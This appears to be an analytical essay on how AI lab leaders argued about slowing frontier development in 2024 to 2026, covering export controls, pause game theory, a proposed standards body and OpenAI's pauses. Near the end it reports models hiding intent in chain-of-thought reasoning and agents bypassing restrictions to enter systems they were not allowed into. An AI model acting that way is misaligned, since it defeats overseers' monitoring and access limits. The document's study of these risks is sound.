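In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* described the essay's vision as "perhaps even securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

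Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled some American ones at lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, mattered more than ever, although some people had concluded that they had failed. He reasoned that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on a smarter model instead of buying fewer chips, so whoever has the most chips still has the advantage.

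Amodei expected that building powerful AI would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. China would have it too if it could get that many chips. Otherwise the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he added, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

In March 2025, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Amodei about talks with China in the interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Amodei supported such talks but was not especially optimistic. He could imagine laws that restrained companies in the United States and allied countries, but with two rival powers racing for something so valuable, he found it "hard to imagine them slowing down significantly". He thought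 more cooperation with China might be possible, however, if strong evidence showed that AI systems were about to act against human interests.

### A lead to spend

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described another use for a lead. The essay is about research into what goes on inside AI models, which he hoped would produce something like an MRI scan for AI. Developers would use it to find a tendency to deceive or seek power that ordinary tests had missed.

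Amodei worried that powerful AI would arrive before interpretability methods were good enough to examine it. He thought export controls could help by creating a "security buffer". If democracies had a clear lead as they approached powerful AI, they might "spend" part of it on improving interpretability and other safety methods, and still get there first. He believed well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. Without them, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

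On January 20, 2026, Amodei and Hassabis spoke on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer more time, but said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling China the chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

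This was a friendlier prospect than a race between superpowers, but it left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, whose leaders would also have had to agree.

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* the following week. In it, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

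He did see a path to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use the resulting buffer to build powerful AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among companies within democracies.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Put together, these texts make an argument in four steps.

1. An authoritarian state that got powerful AI first could dominate other countries and repress its own people, perhaps permanently.
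2. Democracies can't rely on a mutual slowdown, because nobody could enforce it.
3. Export controls hold the authoritarian state back and so lengthen the democracies' lead.
4. Democracies can spend part of that lead on going slower and still arrive first.

The first two steps are reasons not to stop, but the last two allow a limited slowdown that, unlike a conditional pause, does not require a promise from China.

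How limited depends on the size of the lead. If democracies are 12 months ahead and stop for six while China keeps working at its usual pace, they resume with a lead of six months. If they are only three months ahead, the lead is gone halfway through the delay, and they resume three months behind. More generally,

lead left = *L* − *d* × (*c* − *u*)

where *L* is the lead and *d* the length of the slowdown, both in months. *c* is China's speed during the slowdown and *u* is the democracies' speed, each as a share of normal. For a complete stop, *u* is 0. Working at half speed for six months costs three months of lead. So does a complete stop of six months if Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that their own pace falls by half. A slowdown could therefore cost less than it first appears, although nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American work.

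Amodei would not use up the democracies' whole lead by slowing down. He wanted them to move "fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies", but did not say how many months ahead would be comfortable. If six months were enough, a 12-month lead would allow a six-month slowdown, and a seven-month lead would allow only one month.

Even the lead Amodei hoped for looks short for the work he wanted to do with it. In April 2025 he was willing to bet that the AI scan would be reliable within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even the most favorable pair of those dates leaves a gap of more than two years, which is longer than the one- or two-year lead. However, Anthropic was aiming to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei pointed out that every advance in interpretability helps even if the scan is incomplete. The lead would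 therefore still be useful, even if it ended before the scan was reliable.

The two uses of a lead also conflict, because a country has to keep going at full speed to turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage but has to give up some of the lead to build carefully. That choice gets harder as AI comes closer to recursive self-improvement. If software efficiency doubled every month or two, as Eth and Davidson thought possible, a six-month lead would amount to three to six doublings, or an 8-fold to 64-fold advantage in efficiency. The government and companies holding such a lead would be very reluctant to give it up, at the point when more time for safety would be most useful.

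But falling slightly behind may not be a disaster. In June 2026 Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. A country three months behind would be in a far better position, unless self-improvement had already begun to widen the gap. How much a few months matter is one of the main things people who accept his first step could still disagree about.

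### How long the lead is

Amodei gave his clearest estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models in January 2025, when he judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. As the head of a rival company, he has an interest in the matter. He added that Anthropic's own model was still well ahead at real-world coding. Epoch AI came to a similar figure in January 2026. On its capabilities index, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Hassabis told CNBC the same month that Chinese models might be only a matter of months behind.

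So the lead in models appears to have been shorter than the one or two years that Amodei wanted to use. If six months is a comfortable margin, Epoch AI's range leaves between zero and eight months for slowing down. These comparisons cover only released models, and developers in either country may have had better unreleased ones.

Amodei has described a larger American lead in chips than in models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Nvidia was something like four years ahead of Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, and he wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. This lead has so far put American companies only months ahead in models, partly because Chinese developers have also trained on American chips.

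The American lead over China also doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped for six months, the American lead would shrink by a month at most, because OpenAI would carry on. Anthropic would lose customers and influence, but the United States would still be ahead. The China argument is a good reason for the democracies not to stop all their developers at once, but it doesn't explain why any one of those developers can't slow down.

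Amodei saw ordinary competition between companies as an obstacle to slowing down. In an April 2025 footnote, he wrote that he was "quite skeptical" of any slowdown, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI was so valuable. He compared the attempt to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe", though he thought it would be "just barely possible" with truly compelling evidence of danger. By January 2026 he was more hopeful about the companies, at least if governments set common rules and cut off China's supply of chips.

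### Whether export controls lengthen it

Amodei estimated in 2025 that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability about fourfold a year. His estimate can be used to work out how long chip controls might delay a developer. If a developer has equally good methods but only a tenth of the leader's chips, and its chip supply stays the same, it can match the leader's current model once methods are ten times as efficient, which takes about 20 months. With a third of the leader's chips it would need about nine and a half months, and with half, six months.

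Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American companies and that its model was seven to ten months behind. The calculation may match these estimates partly by luck, since it ignores how many of its chips each company used for a particular model. But it still shows why he expected so much from stricter controls. Limiting Chinese developers to a tenth as many chips as the American companies, instead of a third, would about double their delay and give democracies the sort of lead he had in mind.

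In 2025 Amodei thought the controls were working. DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of chips: some it had probably bought before the United States banned them, some that were still legal, and some that had probably been smuggled. Amodei took this as a sign that the loopholes were closing, because otherwise the company would have had only the best chips. In June 2026 he called the controls "a major contributor" to the American lead. He gave no measurement of their effect, and the estimates above don't show the lead growing. The controls may have kept it from shrinking, but it is hard to know how Chinese developers would have done without them.

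American policy did not consistently follow Amodei's recommendations. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China. The next month, Amodei wrote that policymakers had largely rejected his proposals. He compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging about who made the casings.

Theft could undo the controls even if governments enforced them well. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the secrets behind AI models were worth $100 million and were only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them from American companies, and said they "may be succeeding". Slowing down does little good if a rival can copy the leader's methods, or the model itself, in the meantime. The rival would still have fewer chips to run the copy on, so democracies would keep some of their lead,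 but they would have much less time to slow down. Companies that planned to slow down near powerful AI would need very good security first.

The controls may also work for only a limited time. Amodei acknowledged that they might encourage China to develop its own chips, though he thought it was determined to do so anyway. In March 2025, he expected Nvidia's advantage to last about ten years. In January 2026, he wrote more cautiously that controls could slow autocracies for no more than a few years, after which they would build their own chips. A government that wants to use this buffer therefore can't wait indefinitely.

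A lead in chips gives developers spare computing power as well as time. A country with ten times as much computing power as its rival could match the rival's work on capabilities with a tenth of its computers and use the rest for safety research. It would then be slowing down without leaving any computers idle. Amodei has not proposed such a split, which would require competing companies to accept a common limit.

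### Whether anyone could enforce a deal

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, given its value and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". He thought agreement was possible on narrower matters. For example, countries might jointly restrain AI that helps make biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have them.

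Amodei's case for export controls makes a wider agreement look more feasible than he suggests. He argued in 2025 that China couldn't easily smuggle in a million chips, and that a country can hide $1 billion of economic activity but not $10 billion or $100 billion. If so, inspectors should also be able to find a training cluster on that scale.

Amodei could reply that inspectors who find a data center still don't know what its computers are doing, and that a country making its own chips leaves no import records. Better algorithms would also make smaller clusters dangerous over time. These difficulties would make an agreement hard to verify and might keep it from lasting, but they don't show that one is impossible, particularly if it only had to delay development by a few years.

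Amodei's view that China would refuse such an agreement was a forecast, because the US government had not publicly offered one by mid-2026.

Some critics think his way of talking about China makes refusal more likely. A writer for the left-wing magazine Current Affairs objected in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* that Amodei had ignored the "security dilemma", in which one country takes steps it considers defensive, another sees them as aggression and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Chinese officials who read about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage could reasonably decide to spend more on catching up. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, supported the export controls but not the "aggressively adversarial framing".

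The mechanism is plausible, but these critics don't measure it. China was working toward its own advanced chips well before Amodei began writing essays about them, and its government presumably cares more about the controls than about how a chief executive describes them. His rhetoric may hurt a future negotiation more than the present lead. Amodei has tried to limit this damage. He wrote in 2025 that he didn't want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI, only military dominance, and in 2026 he said that ideally every country would eventually join the democracies' coalition.

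Max Tegmark, who organized the 2023 pause letter, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy was fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. He reasoned that if nobody knows how to control AGI, a lead won't protect the country that builds it first, because that country will be the first to lose control of it. Amodei also takes that danger seriously, which is why he wants a buffer. They differ mostly on how long it would take to make powerful AI safe. A lead might provide enough time if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, export controls couldn't produce a long enough lead, and an agreement with China would be the only way to get the time.

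### Whether the China argument cancels the promise

*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critique of Amodei's essay, describes the essay as ending with a commitment to racing. It calls it alarming that the leader with a reputation for responsibility could offer only a path to slight moderation, and that he didn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed. It also suggests a more charitable reading, that Amodei avoided the subject because he couldn't risk being seen raising it.

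In his essays, Amodei acknowledged that taking time to build AI safely was in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He thought a demand to stop would fail and provoke a backlash, but that chip controls and moderate regulation might gain some time. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but wanted more evidence of imminent, concrete danger first.

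This position is coherent and still allows for slowing down, but only with a lead that others have to create and that Anthropic can't use alone. It is also hard to reconcile with the conditional pause that Favaro and Clark offered on Anthropic's behalf, which depends on other developers at or near the frontier. If Chinese developers a few months behind count as near the frontier, and Amodei was right that nobody could get them to stop, that condition could never be met. If only American companies count, governments might be able to meet it with a law.

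The plan would be easier to believe if Amodei had said how long a lead Anthropic would need before it slowed down, because without a figure the company can always judge the current lead too short. He gave one or two years as the lead that controls might produce, but his essays up to June 2026 do not specify the lead Anthropic would need or how much of it the company would use. The revised safety framework that Anthropic published in February 2026 came closest. It provided for delaying development in some circumstances while Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors, but did not define "significant" in months.

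Anthropic did give up time in one case. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe and didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI set off the race anyway, and Amodei thought the delay had real commercial consequences for Anthropic. This is decent evidence that Anthropic would accept commercial losses for the sake of caution, but it delayed only a product release, at a time when it had few customers to lose.

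By June 2026 Amodei was calling for firmer government powers. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside testers examine the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then be able to block or reverse a model's release. He compared this to aircraft regulation.

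A ban on release would still let a company use the blocked model in its own research. Amodei again called for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies, but he did not repeat the argument that they could use their lead to go slower. He wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon". He didn't think governments should act prematurely, but three months later he called for slowing down.

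## Hassabis in 2026: a pause if everyone agreed, then a standards body

Amodei's plan for slowing down depended on a lead over China. Demis Hassabis, who still ran Google DeepMind in the first half of 2026, wanted everyone to slow down together. In January he said he would back a pause if every company and country joined it. In July he proposed an organization that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

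Hassabis made the January remark in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at the World Economic Forum in Davos. When Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, he said, "I think so." He also told a panel at Davos that a somewhat slower pace would be better.

He then described an international institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for the final steps toward AGI. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that he wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists to help work out what humanity wants from the technology. He conceded that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Without it, he would rely on cooperation between the heads of the leading companies, and said he was on good terms with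 nearly all of them.

When WIRED asked Hassabis about a pause in an earlier interview, he said he didn't think "today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk", according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*. His January answer depended on what other people would do rather than on how dangerous AI was. He didn't say in either interview what would make Google stop on its own.

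He told Chang there was a 50 percent chance that AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, would exist by 2030. He thought current systems could not come up with good scientific questions of their own, so by his account at least one of the signs he had listed in 2022 was still missing.

### What "I think so" reveals

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with A's value first.

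| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like a joint pause best. If A is sure that B will pause, A will pause too, because 4 is better than 3. A's only reason to race is the fear that B will. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, then

value of pausing = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

value of racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

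Pausing is better whenever *p* is more than one half, so two leaders who trust each other reasonably well don't need inspectors. Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If a single racer is enough to spoil the pause, and A gives each rival an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 59 percent with five rivals. With seven it is 48 percent, which is low enough that A would rather race.

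Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would get most of the market.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p* to A, which is always one more than pausing. A will therefore race even if it is certain that B will keep its promise, and B will do the same. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would have had if both had paused.

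A penalty can make pausing the better choice here, though more trust does not help. The expected penalty for racing has to be more than 1, so if inspectors catch only half of the companies that cheat, the penalty itself has to be more than 2.

Verification can help even without a formal penalty, if the companies face the same choice every few months. Suppose B takes three months to notice that A is cheating, and then starts racing again. A gains 1 in that quarter and loses 2 in every later quarter, so cheating normally leaves A worse off. But near recursive self-improvement, three months might be enough for A to build a lead that B can never close, so A may cheat anyway.

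Hassabis's answer fits both tables, because a joint pause beats a joint race in each. His answer doesn't show whether Google would keep to a pause if it could gain by breaking it, or how Google would act while others race. In both tables, a company whose rival is racing does better by racing too, so Google could have developed AI at full speed for years without contradicting him.

Later, in a conversation at Stanford in May that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis called the companies' situation a "prisoners' dilemma", the usual name for the game in the second table. He explained that making a system safer takes longer than just releasing it, so "a defector has some advantage". If he is right, his good terms with the other leaders won't be enough. He concluded that the solution had to include some form of government involvement, and that it was urgent.

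At Stanford he also said that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, even if that meant it arrived perhaps ten years later. In the meantime, researchers would have used parts of the work to build specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, so people would not have had to wait for the medical benefits. A joint project would avoid the dilemma only if every serious developer joined, because then it would have nobody to race against.

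### The standards body

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

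AI companies would likewise provide most of the money for the new body, which would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. It would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

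Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had already briefed the Trump administration and the heads of rival companies. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters, and reported that Altman and Musk had called the proposal thoughtful. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

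### Who would call a slowdown

Hassabis mentioned a possible slowdown in only part of one sentence. He wrote that the system could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

He did not specify who would deem a slowdown necessary. The board could decide by vote, the federal agency above it could give an order, or the companies could agree among themselves. A company that would lose billions of dollars by slowing down might veto an agreement but could not veto an order. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, which would matter a good deal if the board decided. "Coordinating" could also mean only that the body would help willing companies slow down.

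The evidence that would justify a slowdown is nearly as unclear, because Hassabis set no threshold at which the whole field should slow down. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) took the proposal to mean that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it uncovered major risks. That is a natural reading, since the tests would be meant to find such risks, but failing a test would be a reason to hold back one model rather than the whole field.

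He also didn't list automated AI research among the abilities that the body should measure, though he warned in the essay that people would need strong safeguards to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems". Amodei had included it in his own plan a month earlier. Hassabis's list was not exhaustive, so the body could add such a test, and it would need one to call a slowdown before self-improvement was well under way.

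Even a good test might come too late, because a developer that shares a model 30 days before release has already trained it and may have been using it for research for months. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommended in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that evaluators get access to models that companies use only internally. They also recommended binding companies to provide access and funding for several years, so that companies couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

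Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled, and that testers should have only provisional confidence in early results. If results were uncertain, development could continue unless companies had to prove their systems safe, which is the rule Suleyman set for Microsoft. Hassabis would require developers to pass a test before deployment, but he did not say who would have to prove what before a slowdown.

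The enforcement also has a gap, because Hassabis described no penalty for a company that ignored a slowdown and kept training in private. The penalty he did describe, losing the American market, would apply to companies that deploy a model without passing the tests. It would be severe, and probably large enough to change a company's choice in the second table.

### Industry control

*A FINRA for AI?* gives a discouraging example from FINRA's record. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labeled no firms in the first year, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply.

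An AI standards body would have more trouble resisting its funders because it would oversee only a handful of companies, each paying a large share of its budget. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asked whether a body funded by the labs could ever "be the one to say stop".

An independent majority on the board would help, but FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, and people still worry about its independence. Nguyen and colleagues would instead separate the sources of funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe", AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. This seems a better safeguard than board composition alone, though someone would have to find the outside money.

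The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a clear timetable for making them mandatory. Hassabis had written only that mandatory testing could follow "quickly" once the tests were effective. Companies that helped design the tests could delay the requirement by disputing whether the tests worked.

Other critics fear that the leading companies would use the body against competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The concern is reasonable for testing, because large companies can afford the lawyers and security staff that a complex process requires. It is weaker for a slowdown, which would bind only the frontier developers. A startup just below the threshold could keep working at full speed and would probably catch up a little.

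### Reach over China

Hassabis wrote that the framework could apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them. If so, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to submit its models for testing. Other countries might also rely on the American tests, as many already rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But as Kahn points out, the body would have no power over a model that a government builds for its own military.

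It also gives the body little influence over how fast Chinese companies develop AI. In January Hassabis thought they might be only six months behind, and within a week of his July essay the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hassabis replies that an American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. Altman had suggested going further, with an American-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies and offer access to models and markets as an incentive, according to Axios. That incentive could work on countries without strong AI of their own, but China has less need of American models. Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the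 start.

In 2023 Hassabis had objected that a pause would not help unless the whole world joined, and in January he was answering a question about a pause that every country joined. The July clause is bolder in one way, because it mentions only the "Frontier Labs" and so would allow a slowdown without China. Hassabis did not explain whether he had changed his mind or expected China to join later.

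### Google's plan and Google's pace

Hassabis published the essay under his own name. A month earlier his employer, Google, had released a similar proposal, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which also called for an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight. Google's version included safety standards and annual audits but no power to slow development. The regulator's board would balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Auditors would send their reports to the regulator confidentially, after companies had a chance to respond to the findings.

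Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objected that a regulator should be able to delay a system when the evidence is incomplete, and that making speed a goal lets companies present caution as a threat to the country. He's right that this would make it harder to call a slowdown. The difference between the two documents suggests that Hassabis had not committed Google to the most demanding part of his plan.

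Google kept expanding and releasing models. In January, Hassabis said that shortages of components such as memory chips might be slowing AI down, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". Albergotti (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that Google was planning an unprecedented expansion of its data centers. A week after the July essay, Google launched three new models. It had delayed a fourth, Gemini 3.5 Pro, reportedly because it wasn't good enough at coding.

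Eleven weeks after the essay, Kavukcuoglu (2026), who had by then taken over Google DeepMind from Hassabis, announced Google's next frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google arranged some independent outside testing of Argon, covered in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), so the company was already doing part of what the standards body would ask. This was all consistent with what Hassabis had said, because no other company had paused and nobody had set up the body.

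Google's researchers have also talked about using AI to speed up their own work. When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, Kavukcuoglu said he was really focused on "what I'll be using tomorrow for my own engineering and research". The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* lists agents that improve Gemini among the next steps he and three colleagues discussed. Two months later Hassabis described self-improving systems as "on the horizon". If Google's agents do start to improve Gemini, Google's staff will see the effect on the pace of research well before any outside tester receives a finished model.

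## July to September 2026: employees and OpenAI's chief scientist ask for slower progress

Two weeks after Hassabis proposed his standards body, employees of companies it would oversee published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatories when it came out on July 28. It had 1,171 the next day and 1,386 by September 19.

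Dario Amodei signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. So did Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta's AI division.

The employees asked for the means to slow AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacked the tools to do so. Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed for another year could still have signed. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported instead that they had urged the government to slow development.

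Some signatories wanted more than the option to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever supported measures of this kind but warned that implementing them badly could make things worse.

The request addresses Hassabis's question about who would monitor the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. It also shows that Amodei's position had shifted somewhat. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because nobody could enforce a deal with China. By signing, he endorsed an effort to develop a way to enforce such a deal.

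The signatories asked the government to act but promised nothing about their own companies. They did not describe the tools or say what evidence would justify using them. In late September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

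### Pachocki's warning

Pachocki went further than the letter in his essay *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

His reasons are partly technical. He thinks the two main ways to align a model are both unreliable. Developers can reward good behavior during training, which works well on average but may fail in situations unlike those in training. They can also give the model texts that encourage good values, but if they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to adapt its well-meaning thoughts to whatever achieves the goal.

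Developers therefore need to watch for failures, and OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In training, the company tries to grade only the results, so that the model gains nothing by hiding a bad intention in its reasoning. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any out.

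This is a more useful reason to slow down than a feeling that AGI is close, because people can test it. A company could plant known misbehavior, measure how often its monitors miss it, and stop scaling if the miss rate exceeds a set limit. Pachocki didn't set a limit, but he wanted documents like OpenAI's safety framework to become mandatory "safety bars" for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

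Pachocki thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI for defense, to secure infrastructure and stop dangerous agents. This is a good argument against one careful company slowing down while others carry on. It is weaker against a slowdown by everyone, since attackers would then have less capable AI too, unless they ignored the agreement. Pachocki also warned against using defense as an excuse for recklessness.

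He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Unlike Hassabis's answer in January, this doesn't depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI would decide what was needed, and even a very slight slowdown would mean a company was no longer scaling at maximum speed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that the essay came three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. It also reported that Altman had shared the essay and called it important, which was an endorsement by the chief executive but not a company policy.

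The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the warning but objected that OpenAI was still working toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). Pachocki had written that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gave this less priority because RSI and automated alignment research were more urgent. Mowshowitz would have preferred AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself.

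The objection is strong because a company could follow this advice without leaving any computers idle. OpenAI answers that an automated researcher can also work on safety, which was part of the case for the targets it set in 2025. Mowshowitz conceded that the two kinds of researcher look very similar, so it would be hard to build one without the other.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

In *Research acceleration*, published the same day as the essay, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the ratio had been below one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* equated this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The total includes the time of all agents working in parallel, including those launched by other agents.

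The figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they accomplished. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. OpenAI also cautioned that its data on agent use missed some of the tools its staff used, and that "researcher" included managers and people who build infrastructure.

By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000, so the heaviest users probably account for much of the total. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

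OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward RSI. This would help outsiders notice when a promise to slow down near RSI should take effect, if the companies published the right numbers. The number of agent-workdays would be a poor trigger. It would fall if a new model did the same work in half the time, even though research had become easier to automate, and it would rise if researchers launched more agents that achieved nothing.

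A better trigger would be the share of long research tasks that agents finish without human help. OpenAI already estimates something like this, but it uses AI to judge whether a task succeeded and how long a person would have taken. Regulators would need to define how to judge both, or each company could choose the definitions that suited it.

### OpenAI's interruptions

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times between July and September, after AI agents bypassed restrictions and entered systems they were not supposed to, and after tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Several interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

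| When | What stopped | For how long | By choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | The service that ran isolated software environments for training | Temporarily, with tighter restrictions afterwards | An emergency response to a breach |
| July to August | RL on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes |
| From August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Until each piece of work met them | Partly, because OpenAI's safety framework called for a pause |
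| August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold on August 18 | Yes |
| Late September | Training of the latest models | Less than a week, until October 1 | Yes |

OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

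The July shutdown is weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down out of caution, since almost any company would take a compromised system offline. The two-week pause is better evidence. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

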